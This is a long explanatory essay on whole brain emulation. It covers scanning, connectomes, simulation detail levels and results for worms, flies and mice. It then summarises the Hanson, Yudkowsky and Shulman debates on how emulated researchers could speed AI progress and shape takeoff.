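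The term "emulation" comes from computing, where an emulator lets a modern computer run software written for an old one by reproducing what the old machine's processor and memory did. Its programmer has to know what each instruction does, but not how an old chess program chooses its moves. If every instruction works correctly, the chess program plays as it always did. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that engineers could copy a brain the same way. The engineers would need a database of the brain's parts and the rules by which each part changes from moment to moment, but not an explanation of how the parts add up to intelligence.

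Copying a brain is different from imitating what it produces. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an LLM trained on someone's diary. The LLM might write convincingly in the diarist's style, but if asked about a childhood event the diary never mentioned, it would probably make something up. An emulation of the diarist's brain would either have the memory or lack it.

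### From a brain to a running program

Researchers first record the activity of the animal's neurons while it is alive, because they will need the recordings to tune and test the model. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, nobody has yet recorded every spike, the brief electrical pulse a neuron sends, from more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. The best coverage so far is about 80% of the brain in young zebrafish and about half the neurons in a roundworm, usually recorded too slowly to tell one spike from the next.

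Technicians then preserve the brain with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph every slice with an electron microscope. The thinnest nerve fibres are only about 50 nanometres wide, so each pixel can cover no more than 10 to 20 nanometres. This stage only copies the brain's structure, so it requires good chemistry and reliable machines but no knowledge of what any part of the brain does.

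Next, software lines up the images, follows each neuron from slice to slice and marks the synapses. The result is a connectome, a map of the neurons and their connections. The software has to recognise what a synapse looks like, but this step doesn't depend on what the synapse is for.

A connectome is a still picture, so someone has to supply the equations that set it in motion, and here copying is no longer enough. The simplest model in common use is the "leaky integrate-and-fire" neuron, whose voltage V changes according to

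τ × dV/dt = (V_rest − V) + R × I

Here, I is the incoming current, R is the neuron's electrical resistance, V_rest is its voltage at rest, and τ determines how quickly charge leaks away. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and V resets. Suppose the resting and reset voltages are −70 millivolts, the threshold is −50 millivolts, and τ is 20 milliseconds. An input strong enough to push the voltage toward −40 makes the neuron fire about every 22 milliseconds, or 45 times a second. An input that can push it only toward −55 never makes it fire. Electron microscope images don't show any of these numbers directly.

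The model also needs a body and surroundings, or it would have nothing to sense and no way to act. Sandberg and Bostrom expected this to be comparatively easy. They estimated that simulating surroundings convincing to every sense would take several hundred trillion operations a second, a tiny fraction of what the emulated brain would need. They added that an emulation might need time to learn to use its new body.

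The last step is to check the emulation, and lifelike behaviour isn't enough. In *The digital sphinx* (2026), Tuthill and three colleagues at the University of Washington connected a roundworm's wiring to a simulated fly's body, using an artificial neural network trained to turn signals from the worm's motor neurons into leg movements. The combined model walked very realistically, although worms have no legs, and its makers call it "biologically meaningless". A better test also compares the model's neural activity with recordings that the modellers didn't use. Experimenters can then silence or stimulate the same neurons in both the model and the animal to see whether they respond alike.

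### How much detail is enough

The roadmap distinguishes eleven levels of detail. At level 1 the program represents whole mental functions, and at level 11 it tracks quantum interactions. Coarse models need relatively little computing power, but someone has to understand in detail what each brain region computes. Very fine models need less of this understanding, since the basic mechanics of molecules is well known, but they need impossible amounts of computing power. Emulation depends on a workable level existing in between.

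These are estimates for running a human brain in real time:

| Level | What the program tracks | Memory (terabytes) | Operations per second | Date of estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 50 | 10^15 | 2008 |
| 4 | Individual neurons' spikes and the state of each synapse | 8,000 | 10^18 | 2008 |
| 5 | Also ion channels, currents and voltages within each neuron | 10,000 | 10^22 | 2008 |
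| 6 | Also concentrations of signalling and metabolic chemicals | 1 million | 10^25 | 2008 |
| 8 | Also proteins, gene activity and the states of protein complexes | 100 million | 10^27 | 2008 |
| 10 | Individual molecules | 3 × 10^14 | 10^43 | 2008 |
| About 4 to 5 | Neurons with one to five compartments | 1,300 to 2,600 | 3 × 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 | 2025, scaled up from mouse |

The roadmap's figure for level 4 seems miscalculated, since its inputs (10^15 connections, 10 operations each, 1,000 times a second) multiply to 10^19. The last row multiplies Zanichelli and colleagues' estimate for one mouse neuron by the 86 billion neurons in a human brain. The result is only a rough guide, because human and mouse neurons differ.

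With chips that perform 10^15 operations a second, the 2008 estimates imply that running an emulation at normal speed would take about 1,000 chips at level 4, 10 million at level 5 and 10 billion at level 6. A slower emulation would need fewer chips. At level 5, 100,000 chips would run one at a hundredth of normal speed.

Sandberg and Bostrom also forecast when a million dollars would buy enough processing power. Their dates ranged from 2019 to 2042 for level 4, from 2033 to 2068 for level 5 and from 2044 to 2087 for level 6, depending on which hardware trend continued.

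Whether a given level of detail is enough depends on scale separation, which means that behavior at that level can be predicted without modeling the smaller details beneath it. The voltages in a computer chip fluctuate constantly, but we can predict what a program will do without tracking them, because all that matters is whether each bit is a 0 or a 1. In turbulent water, small eddies alter large ones, so a model that leaves out the small ones soon becomes inaccurate. If the brain has scale separation at the level of synapses, a simple rule can stand in for all the chemistry inside each synapse. If it has no scale separation at any level, emulation is infeasible.

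Nobody knows which comparison is right. In experiments, stimulating a single neuron can influence an animal's decision about what it senses, so small disturbances sometimes matter. Most of the experts at the 2007 workshop thought a level between 4 and 6 would be enough. Two were more optimistic about coarser models, and two thought early emulations might need parts of levels 8 or 9. According to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a discussion of Bostrom's book, the physicist Richard Jones argues that an emulation would have to model the brain down to its molecules, which would make the project infeasible.

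Sandberg and Bostrom ask only that an emulation stay within the range of what the original brain might have done, not that it match the original spike for spike. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so tiny errors would soon make the emulation and the original diverge. They accept this divergence because real brains are full of noise and work anyway.

The most direct way to find the right level is to build a very detailed model of a small animal and remove one kind of detail at a time. For example, if the model without gap junctions (direct electrical links between neurons) still behaves and responds like the animal, larger emulations of that kind of brain might not need them either. This can't be done yet because nobody has a detailed model that works well enough to start from.

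### The algorithms that emulation needs

Tracing neurons through the images is hard because errors add up. A fibre one millimetre long crosses 50,000 slices, each 20 nanometres thick. If the software makes a mistake on one slice in 100,000, about 39% of such fibres will contain at least one. The risk grows with length, and the longest human fibres run from the brain to the lower spine. A single mistake can merge two neurons or cut off everything beyond that point, so people have to check the results.

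In 2018, reconstructing one fly neuron took about 11 hours of human work. Zanichelli and colleagues report that neural networks had cut this to 19 minutes for FlyWire, a map of an adult fly's brain published in 2024. Mouse neurons are larger and more complicated, and checking the local branches of one difficult neuron in the cortex takes about 40 hours. PATHFINDER, an AI system announced in 2025, reportedly makes checking 84 times faster on high-quality images, which would cut 40 hours to about half an hour. Other researchers are trying to give each neuron its own combination of proteins as a barcode, so that software can match up its pieces even where a slice is missing.

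A perfect connectome would still leave out the strength of each synapse. Electron microscope images give clues, such as a synapse's size, but reveal little about the molecules that determine its effect. A newer method, expansion microscopy, swells the tissue to between 4 and 40 times its original width so that light microscopes can resolve synapses. It also lets researchers label particular proteins.

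Modellers can instead adjust the unknown values until the model's activity matches recordings, but very different values can produce the same activity. If neurons A and B always fire together just before C does, a recording can't show which of them makes C fire, but stimulating A alone can. A fly with 140,000 neurons has nearly 20 billion pairs to test, counting each direction separately. Only about 0.01% of these pairs are directly connected, so a connectome could reduce the task to about 2 million pairs if unconnected neurons have little direct effect on each other.

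An emulation also needs rules for plasticity, the way synapses change with experience. A scan captures one moment, so without such rules an emulated person might keep old memories but be unable to form new lasting ones. Some synapses change within minutes, while neurons can take days or weeks to grow new branches. Current methods mostly can't track these changes reliably in living tissue, and nobody has yet catalogued the brain's learning rules.

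The program must also run efficiently. A leaky integrate-and-fire neuron takes as few as 4 to 40 arithmetic operations per millisecond of simulated time, while a model that follows individual types of ion channel can take more than 1,000. Programmers can save work by updating a synapse only when a signal reaches it. If a neuron fires once a second, each of its synapses then needs one update a second instead of 1,000. For large brains, memory is now a tighter limit than arithmetic. By the 2025 estimate in the table, storing the brain would take 4,500 to 9,000 chips with 288 gigabytes each, while about 350 at most would be enough for the arithmetic.

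Whole brain emulation doesn't require anyone to know the core algorithm for general intelligence, if there is one. For example, a plasticity rule might be that a synapse gets stronger whenever the neuron on one side fires just before the neuron on the other. An engineer could apply that rule to 100 trillion synapses without knowing why it allows a person to learn chess. Someone designing brain-like AGI from scratch would need at least part of that explanation to know which features of the brain to keep.

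However, engineers who copy a brain without understanding how it works will find mistakes harder to fix. If an emulated brain stops firing or has a seizure, the cause could be any of thousands of approximations in the model. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that engineers need some understanding of what brain circuits do, to decide which data to collect and to recognise when a model has gone wrong.

### The worm that nobody has fully emulated

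The roundworm *C. elegans* has 300 neurons. John White, Sydney Brenner and colleagues published its wiring in 1986 after 15 years of work, much of it spent tracing neurons by hand on printed photographs. They combined images from several worms and found about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions. Forty years later, nobody has a program that does everything the worm can do.

Zanichelli and colleagues describe the main attempts. OpenWorm, a community project that began in 2011, produced a virtual worm that crawls. Signals passed from its neurons to its body but not back, and it couldn't follow smells, seek a comfortable temperature or learn. BAAIWorm, from 2024, sent signals both ways and modelled 136 neurons in detail. Its only behaviour is to move in a realistic zigzag toward an attractive chemical. Its makers had direct electrical measurements for only five representative neurons,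 and they tuned the connections until the overall activity looked right.

One reason for the slow progress is that much of the worm's signalling doesn't follow its wiring. Researchers stimulated neurons one at a time and measured the response in others, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often differed from what the connectome predicted, because neurons also release chemicals that act beyond the synapse. The worm has more than 300 neuropeptides, which are one kind of these chemicals, and no simulation includes them. Many of its neurons also send signals of varying strength instead of spikes. The wiring itself varies too, and 40% to 50% of synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age.

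Forty years without an emulation is good evidence that a wiring diagram alone isn't enough, but weaker evidence that emulation can't work, because for most of that time nobody could collect the other data it requires. Scientists first controlled worm neurons with light in 2005, and they still haven't recorded 90% of a worm's neurons at once. The field is also small, and Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

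### The fruit fly

Simulations of the fruit fly have had more success with much less tuning. Philip Shiu, who also co-wrote the *State of Brain Emulation Report*, led a 2024 project that turned the FlyWire connectome into a working model of more than 127,000 simple integrate-and-fire neurons. The effect of a spike on a receiving neuron was the number of synapses onto it from the spiking neuron times W, a single number for the whole brain, with a negative sign if the spiking neuron was inhibitory. With ten inhibitory synapses, for example, each spike had an effect of −10W.

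The team set W so that activating the fly's sugar sensors made a neuron that extends the mouthparts fire at about 80% of its maximum rate. They then predicted the effects of activating or silencing other neurons involved in feeding and in cleaning the antennae. Experiments on real flies agreed with 91% of 164 predictions.

That result is impressive for a model with one adjustable number, and it suggests that wiring determines much of what these circuits do. But both behaviours are fairly direct responses to touch or taste, and the team used the feeding circuit to set W. The model also left out gap junctions and most effects of chemicals such as dopamine. Its neurons stayed silent until stimulated, whereas a real fly's brain is always active. As of 2025, no simulation had reproduced that background activity across the whole brain.

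Another 2024 model, by Lappalainen and colleagues, shows how training can fill in what a scan leaves out. It used the wiring of part of the fly's visual system, repeated to cover about 45,000 neurons, but the properties of each cell type were unknown. The researchers estimated them by training the model to detect motion in film clips. The trained model reproduced known features of the fly's visual system, including cells that prefer a particular direction of movement. The results depended heavily on having the correct wiring and on knowing which synapses excite and which inhibit. This approach works when researchers know what a circuit is for, but often they don't know.

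In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems presented a simulated fly with a brain of 139,255 integrate-and-fire neurons and about 50 million synapses, connected to a virtual body. It walks, turns and cleans its antennae. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) reports that the simulation has no rules for plasticity and so can't form memories. The article also gives its behavioural accuracy as 91%, but that figure is probably the score from Shiu's 164 predictions, not a measurement of the virtual fly's behaviour.

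A more complete map than the FlyWire connectome, which stops at the neck, came out in September 2026. It covers a male fly's brain, its nerve cord (the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord), and the connections between them. *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (Popular AI, 2026) puts it at about 166,700 neurons. *果蝇版黑客帝国来了！* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that the map took ten years to make and required 44 person-years of checking by hand, or roughly half an hour per neuron. Two days after its release, a graduate student using GPT-6 Astra had connected it to a fly in the video game Minecraft.

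Other people soon posted videos of the connectome playing Doom, trading Bitcoin and hitting targets in the rhythm game Beat Saber. Neuroscientist Patrick Mineault examined these demonstrations in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026). He concludes that nobody has uploaded a fly, and that most of the projects with available code don't show a full loop from sensation to movement. The simulated fly in the Beat Saber video, for example, had trained on a single song, couldn't play others and made little use of visual input. As with the worm that walked on a fly's legs, much of the skill may come from the components that programmers trained around the connectome.

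### Mice and people

The largest detailed map of a mammal's brain, published by the MICrONS consortium in 2025, covers one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain. The volume contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. The team had already recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons over six days while the living mouse watched visual stimuli, so researchers can compare what a neuron did with what it was connected to. But by January 2025 they had checked the long output fibres of only about 1,700 neurons.

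A separate 2025 project used 900 minutes of recordings from the visual cortex to train a neural network that accurately predicts how individual neurons will respond to new films. The network could be adapted to new mice by retraining only the parts that handle input and output. But it is a simulation, not an emulation, because it learned from the neurons' activity and made no use of their wiring. It also covers only the visual cortex and can't control a mouse.

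Earlier attempts to build realistic pieces of mammalian cortex had to guess the wiring. The Blue Brain Project built a model of rat cortex with 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses. The project connected neurons where their simulated branches came close together, then removed connections until the totals matched real tissue. The model's activity resembled that of a living brain in several tests. Critics replied that many different circuits could produce similar activity, so the match didn't show that the model produced it the way a brain does.

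Scanning a whole mouse brain would take twenty of the fastest electron microscopes about four years, running continuously, and produce about an exabyte of data (a million terabytes). Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that checking the traced neurons could cost more than $1 billion at current prices. Checking a difficult cortical neuron typically costs $400. At that rate, checking all 70 million neurons in the brain would cost $28 billion, but about three quarters of them are in the cerebellum, where most are small and should be easier to check. If PATHFINDER's 84-fold improvement holds for ordinary images and cuts costs by the same factor, the $28 billion would fall to about $330 million.

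A human brain is about 2,400 times as large as a mouse's. At the same speed, one microscope would need about 190,000 years to scan it, so 10,000 microscopes would need 19 years. The images would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, compared with an estimated 16 zettabytes of digital storage worldwide in 2025. Compression could shrink the images by a factor of up to 128, to about 20 exabytes, which a few very large data centres could hold. The largest piece of human brain anyone has mapped at this resolution is about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole. The first release of that map included only 104 fully checked cells.

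Simulations with as many neurons as a human brain already exist, but their wiring is mostly generated from statistics. One simulated 68 billion neurons of a human-sized cerebellum on Japan's K supercomputer and reproduced a reflex that moves the eyes. It ran 578 times slower than a real brain, so a minute of activity took almost ten hours to simulate. Such projects show that computers can simulate this many neurons, which was in serious doubt in 2008. They don't reproduce any person's memories or skills, since nobody has scanned the connections that would hold them.

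Experts have been sharply divided on emulation as a route to human-level AI. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* describes a survey by Bostrom and Vincent Müller in which participants chose the research approaches that might contribute most. Among people at AGI conferences, 46% chose whole brain emulation, compared with 0% among the 100 most cited AI researchers. The survey is more than ten years old and predates every connectome of an adult fly.

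Nobody can record most of the neurons in a large living brain. Light scatters in tissue, so microscopes can pick out single cells only in roughly the outer 1.5 millimetres of a mouse's brain. The best recordings cover about a million of the mouse's 70 million neurons. To emulate a mouse or human brain, engineers will therefore have to infer how most neurons behave from their structure and molecules.

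Zebrafish may soon provide a good test of whether this is possible. Researchers have recorded more than 70,000 neurons across nearly the whole brain of one young fish and then imaged the same brain with an electron microscope. In 2025 they expected to finish its connectome in about a year. If a model built from the fish's structure can predict recordings that weren't used to build it, the same method might work in brains too large to record. Otherwise, engineers would still have to guess how to make an emulation run, even with a perfect scan of a human brain.

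## How emulation would change the algorithmic work that remains

A working emulation of a human brain would be a general intelligence, even if no one knew the core algorithm. Engineers would no longer have to find a design, because they would have copied one. They would still have to make it cheaper and faster to run, and more intelligent if they wanted superintelligence.

### Making a copied brain cheaper

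Hanson described a possible scenario in "Emulations Go Foom", one of the 2008 posts in his book with Yudkowsky. The first successful project copies a brain in as much detail as it can, since its priority is an emulation that works well enough to hold a conversation. Its engineers then try many shortcuts, checking each time that the emulated person is still sane. Hanson expected efficiency to improve easily by several orders of magnitude, after which further gains would quickly become hard to find. A few key insights would help a lot, but most progress would come from many small improvements.

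Yudkowsky didn't see how engineers could make an emulation vastly more efficient without understanding the software. He wrote that this was a much stronger claim than saying they could emulate a whole bird. He added that anyone who could make emulated people a thousand times more efficient without driving them insane could also make them smarter. Hanson answered that he was measuring efficiency relative to a first emulation, which would probably contain far more detail than it needed.

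Hanson's answer is convincing for the early gains, because leaving out unnecessary detail takes trial and error but no theory of intelligence. By the 2008 roadmap's estimates, an emulation that tracks only spikes and synapses needs at least a thousand times less computation than one that also tracks the currents inside each neuron. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 memo, estimates that updating a synapse only when a spike arrives would make the whole simulation 10 to 50 times faster in practice.

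Even after savings like these, the memo estimates that emulating one person would take 10,000 to 40,000 chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100, mainly to hold the state of the synapses in memory. With 20,000 chips at $2 an hour each, an hour of emulation costs $40,000, compared with about $200 for an hour of a senior knowledge worker's time. Another thousandfold gain would cut this to 20 chips and $40 an hour. That may be possible, since one estimate cited in the memo is that the brain's useful work takes only about 10^15 operations a second, 300 to 1,000 times fewer than the emulation would use.

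Engineers might get part of the way by training a smaller neural network to imitate the emulation. The memo's guess is that imitating a few seconds of someone's behaviour this way would take fairly little compute, but it expresses much less confidence about imitating how a person's beliefs develop over months or years.

The alternative is to work out what the brain's circuits compute and replace them with shorter programs. Reducing the computation an emulation needs then becomes the same work as looking for the core algorithm. Engineers who keep removing what isn't needed should end up with a short program if the cortex runs on one learning rule, and a long one if it runs on hundreds of specialised mechanisms.

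### Engineers who copy themselves

The researcher Carl Shulman replied to Hanson the same day in *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff* (Shulman, 2008), arguing that emulations could do all this work. Once an emulation costs less to run than a skilled worker's wage, the project can copy its own engineers. The copies already know the project's design, can run at high speed to learn whatever else they need, and can then be copied themselves. The main limit on progress is then the hardware to run them on, not the supply of experts.

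Shulman put this as an equation:

ds/dt = h × e(s)

Here s is the research done so far, in researcher-years, h is the amount of hardware, and e is the number of emulated researchers that each unit of hardware can run. As research accumulates, e rises. This is the same feedback as in a software intelligence explosion, with hardware as a separate variable.

Suppose a project has done 50,000 researcher-years of work, and every doubling of that total doubles the efficiency of its emulations. If it has enough hardware for 5,000 emulated engineers at human speed, the next doubling takes about seven years. If a government gives it a thousand times as much hardware, each doubling takes two and a half days, and ten doublings take less than a month. Shulman expected a government to do something like this, using a large share of the country's server farms to run many millions of copies.

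The example assumes that five million engineers achieve a thousand times as much as five thousand and never have to wait for an experiment, so the real process would be slower. It also assumes that each emulation already needs few chips. The memo projects about 40 million H100-equivalents worldwide at the end of 2026, enough for only 2,000 emulations at 20,000 chips each. After a thousandfold gain in efficiency, the same chips could run two million. Shulman's explosion can therefore start only after human engineers, perhaps with a few emulated colleagues, have made most of Hanson's easy gains.

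Hanson accused Shulman of a basic economic confusion. Suppose an emulated engineer costs $50 an hour to run and could be rented out for $200 an hour. Each hour the project uses the engineer for its own research then costs it $200 in lost income, rather than $50, and a rival with money can buy research at the same price. Shulman answered that the project would have good reason to keep its emulations to itself for a while, since anyone who got hold of the design could copy it.

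This disagreement is mostly about whether one project would get far ahead. If the project rents out its engineers, research gets cheaper for everyone, and emulations still improve quickly. Hanson couldn't see how the leader could be much more than a year ahead of its closest competitors. A one-year lead, modest in most industries, would be enormous if efficiency doubled every few days.

### Emulated researchers and the core algorithm

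Emulated scientists could also look for the core algorithm. Suppose finding it would take a field of 5,000 people 20 years, or 100,000 person-years. A thousand emulations running at 100 times human speed would do 100,000 person-years of work a year, so if output is proportional to headcount, they would finish in one year.

Adding researchers usually increases output less than proportionally, because they duplicate each other's work and wait for each other's results. If output grows with the square root of headcount, 5,000 people produce only about 2.2 times as much as 1,000. A project that would take a thousand people about 45 years at normal speed would take a thousand emulations about five months at 100 times that speed. The harder the work is to divide, the more useful it is to have faster researchers rather than more of them.

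Waiting for experiments could remove most of this advantage. Suppose that two of the original 20 years are spent waiting for experiments that emulations can't speed up. The other 18 years shrink to about five months, so the search takes almost two and a half years in total. If half of the 20 years is spent waiting, the search takes more than ten years. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* examines a formula that economists use when one input can only partly replace another. With one choice of settings and a fixed amount of computing power, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up AI software progress only about 30 times. Twenty years of work would then take at least eight months.

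Running at 100 times human speed may also be out of reach. According to the memo, a detailed simulation has to update its neurons every tenth of a millisecond of simulated time, and all the chips have to finish one step before any of them starts the next. At five times human speed, each step can take at most 20 microseconds. The arithmetic takes about 11, which leaves about 9 for the chips to exchange signals. At ten times human speed, even the arithmetic doesn't fit, and at 100 times, a whole step would have to finish in roughly the time it takes to send one message across the network and get a reply.

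At five times human speed, a thousand emulations do 5,000 person-years of work a year. If output is proportional to headcount, that matches the original human field, and the search still takes 20 years. If output grows with the square root of headcount, the search takes about nine years. The emulations would also occupy 20 million chips, half of the projected world total, and the experiments might need those chips. The first emulations could therefore arrive without speeding up AI research much, though simpler emulations or purpose-built chips could later run faster.

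However, these figures are based on the assumption that an emulated researcher is equivalent to a human one. A project could train one specialist and make a thousand copies. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, suggests saving an emulation's state when it is rested and most productive, starting a copy from that state for each short task, and deleting the copy afterwards. This might increase output severalfold for tasks that take less than an hour, but only if the emulated people accept deletion as part of the job.

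### Finding the algorithm before an emulation runs

Research on emulation might reveal the core algorithm before any emulation works. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net-harmful by default* argues that nobody can build a whole emulation without first producing partial ones. A partial emulation is anything that reproduces some of what makes brains powerful, even an accurate long-term model of one neuron. Some parts of the brain are much easier to measure and model than others, so researchers will understand those parts well before they can emulate a person, and AI developers will probably use that knowledge. The author thinks that solving anywhere from 5% to 95% of the problem would do harm by speeding up ordinary AI.

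The brain's learning rules are the most likely source of such spillover. An emulation needs them to be useful as a researcher, and they are also what someone looking for the brain's core algorithm most wants to know. An AI developer could test a newly discovered rule by putting it into an ordinary neural network and seeing whether the network learned better, without needing a scanned human brain.

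Machine learning could produce spillover in another way. If researchers can't measure how some neurons change, they may train an artificial network to fill the gap. The essay describes a hypothetical hybrid that behaves just like a person for 30 seconds and then slowly diverges as its artificial learning rules take effect. It would be a poor emulation, but it might be a capable AI.

In the discussion below the essay, Byrnes agreed that a project aiming at a true human emulation would be dangerous in this way, but he made an exception for mapping the brain's connections. He worries about people finding out how the cortex learns, and he thinks small studies have already measured nearly everything about a cortical column that a whole-brain map would, since the same circuits recur throughout the cortex. He expects a map to help more with the steering part of the brain, which contains a few thousand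 distinctive groups of neurons. Researchers carefully characterise about ten of these groups a year. Understanding the steering part would tell people more about what a brain-like AI might want than about how to build one.

The memo's author doubts that spillover matters much, and estimates that spending $100 million on emulation before AGI would bring AGI forward by only about a day. The estimate assumes that neuroscience contributes little to AI and that emulation is a small part of neuroscience. The one-day figure is an average, so it is compatible with a 1-in-1,000 chance of bringing AGI forward by three years. If the cortex uses a compact algorithm that AI developers lack, the effect could be very large. If the brain has no such algorithm, or developers already have something equally good, emulation research would occasionally give them a useful component.

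### Improving a mind that nobody understands

If the first emulations run before anyone finds the algorithm, turning them into superintelligences could still be difficult. Chalmers calls a method of making intelligent systems "extendible" if people can easily improve it to make more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction isn't obviously extendible, because getting better at conceiving children doesn't make the children more intelligent. Machine learning probably is, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer.

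Chalmers doubts that emulation is extendible, because beyond a certain point, emulating a brain more accurately only brings the result closer to the original person. Running the emulation faster doesn't help either, since he treats speed and intelligence as separate. Reaching superintelligence would require a different method, which emulations could help find, for instance by doing research quickly or by letting scientists study a brain in perfect detail. Chalmers thinks such a method would probably take over soon after the first emulation.

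Shulman's 2010 paper describes how a project might improve emulations without understanding them. It could give thousands or millions of copies different kinds of education, or alter their software to imitate the effects of drugs, surgery or genetic changes. Shulman expects most of the software changes to leave the copies impaired or mentally ill, but a few might make them more productive. The project would keep the best copies and start the next round of experiments from them.

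Suppose that one change in 1,000 raises productivity by 1%, and that each test takes a month of the emulation's own time. A project that tests 1,000 copies at a time, each with a different change, would find about one improvement per round. It would need about 70 rounds to double productivity, which would take roughly 14 months at five times human speed. This is optimistic, because a 1% gain is hard to detect and changes that help separately may interfere with each other. Even so, people could improve a mind without understanding it, though probably not within days.

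Evidence from medicine suggests such changes would be risky. According to the memo, people can lose a lot of brain tissue and still think and speak, while antidepressants, sleep loss and even a small change in one gene can alter mood, memory or style of thought. The machinery that changes the brain over hours and days seems more delicate than the machinery that produces its immediate responses, and building a better learner would require altering the more delicate machinery.

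Byrnes goes further and considers emulation without understanding completely impractical. He says that even the fastest modern computer couldn't run the 1972 video game Pong in real time by simulating every transistor in the original machine. The comparison overstates the difficulty of emulating a brain, because neurons operate over milliseconds, far more slowly than transistors, so the simulation has much more time for each step. But Pong does show how useful it is to know what a machine is for, since anyone who understands the game can rewrite it in a few pages of code, and nobody can do the equivalent for a copied brain.

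### Which ingredient arrives last

*Why early singularities are softer* (Sandberg, 2010) argues that how sharply AI takes off could depend on which of the things it needs arrives last. It is based on a talk that Anders Sandberg, a co-author of the emulation roadmap, gave with Shulman. If the software is ready before the hardware, the first human-level AI will run on about the biggest computer its makers can afford. They won't have the hardware to run many more copies, so the pace of computer improvement will limit growth at first. If the hardware is ready first, computers will keep getting better while researchers look for the software, and the first AI will have a large hardware overhang to expand into.

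Suppose hardware doubles in power every two years. If the software arrives 20 years after a large computer could first have run it, a large computer of that day can run about 1,000 copies immediately. If the software arrives as soon as a large computer can run one copy, it will take almost seven more years before one can run even ten.

Sandberg thought software might well come last. Computing power had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but AI had not improved proportionately. New algorithms need rare insights and experiments that must be done in sequence, so 10,000 people working for one year probably can't achieve as much as 1,000 people working for ten. He concluded that it is hard to argue coherently for a takeoff that is both late and smooth.

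This conclusion assumes that the missing software arrives all at once. If it comes in useful pieces, even a late takeoff can be gradual.

Sandberg suggested that people worried about a sharp late takeoff could try to bring about an early, hardware-limited one based on emulation. James Miller, an economist who contributed to the 2008 debate, described a scenario in which the first emulation runs on billions of dollars' worth of rented hardware and takes ten seconds to think what a person thinks in one. Everyone would see that emulation would become cheaper, and would have years to prepare before emulations dominated the economy. Miller wasn't reassured, because governments would also have those years to race each other.

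An early emulation might not stay limited by hardware for long, though. If Hanson is right about the easy gains, engineers who cut the first emulation's computing needs by a factor of a thousand can run a thousand emulations on the same chips. The soft start would then give way to the same overhang as in the late case, as quickly as the engineers could make those reductions.

Scanning could also be the last technology to be ready. Suppose computers are plentiful and researchers have already emulated mice, but nobody has scanned a human brain. People would see the first scan coming because of the size of the project. The memo estimates that scanning a human brain in a year would take about 16,000 microscopes, 1,000 to 2,000 laboratory workers and $1 billion to $2 billion in microscope parts. But people would have little practice with weaker versions of a human emulation, because a partly scanned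 brain can't do part of a person's job. Once the scan was complete and the emulation worked, the project could make as many copies of that person as the hardware allowed.

*Superintelligence Reading Group 3* compares this to stealing a technology. If an advanced civilisation kept its nanotechnology in a locked box nearby, people could spend years getting better at picking locks without getting any nanotechnology, then get all of it when the lock opened. A participant objected that copying and understanding usually go together, so people might learn useful principles from the brain long before they could copy it. This spillover would make the jump smaller.

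The transition may be most abrupt if neuroscience is the last part of emulation to be completed. Many stored brain scans and the hardware to run them could already exist while one rule of synaptic change was still unknown. Once someone found that rule, several emulated people might start running within weeks. Sandberg warned that neuroscience could hold up emulation in this way and build up the same overhang as in ordinary AI. This would be a version of the missing-insight claim, but the insight would be about how to copy intelligence and might explain very little about intelligence itself.

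Nobody knows which order to expect. In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, Sandberg (2014) simulated many histories with different assumptions about funding, computing, scanning and neuroscience. The technology that delayed emulation varied between histories. In the model, emulation had a significant chance of arriving before 2064, if it is feasible at all.

### Hanson's world of emulations

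In his 2016 book *The Age of Em* ("em" is short for emulation), Hanson imagined in detail an era in which emulations do most of the work while ordinary AI remains far behind. Since an employer can copy a worker for the price of the hardware, competition drives wages down to about the cost of running an emulation. According to Shulman, the economy could double every few weeks or less under Hanson's models. Researchers keep looking for better designs for minds, but they find the easy improvements first, and Hanson expected the remaining ones to be very hard.

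Hanson based this partly on asking experienced AI researchers how far their own subfields had come toward human ability in 20 years. They typically said 5% to 10% of the way. At that rate, reaching human ability would take two to four centuries. In a grant proposal on the website of Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, he distinguishes three routes to human-level AI: emulation, a fairly steady accumulation of software tools, and a more dramatic breakthrough in the design of minds.

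Shulman asked Hanson when ordinary AI would arrive. He asked whether someone who could study for a hundred years in one working day, then split into a million copies running a thousand times faster than a human, would really fail to design a superhuman AI within a month. On this view, emulations are a brief stage before AI designed by people or emulated people.

If the one-algorithm claim is true and the algorithm is still unknown, Shulman's view is much more plausible. Emulated researchers might find the algorithm within months or years. If the resulting AI needed as little compute as Byrnes expects, it could run on a single gaming card, while an emulation still needed 20 or 20,000 chips. Emulations would soon be obsolete, and the hard takeoff would still happen, but in a world where some researchers already think much faster than people. Hanson's era could last only if the algorithm were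 exceptionally hard to find, even for emulations.

If the claim is false, how much emulation would speed up the remaining work depends mainly on how many emulations there are and how fast they run. Suppose AGI needs ten million person-years of work on thousands of separate parts. Two thousand emulations at five times human speed would take a thousand years, ignoring any help from ordinary AI. A million emulations at 100 times human speed would take about five weeks if the work divided perfectly and experiments never held it up. Hanson's "long accumulation" could therefore take years of the emulations' subjective time but only weeks on the calendar. His two to four centuries would shrink to two to four years if the same number of researchers thought 100 times faster.

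Whether one algorithm suffices would then affect the shape of the takeoff more than its length. If no single algorithm does, AI would improve one job at a time, and emulations could learn from many generations of intermediate systems. People living at normal speed might still see the whole process as a jump.

### Emulation and the pace of AI in 2026

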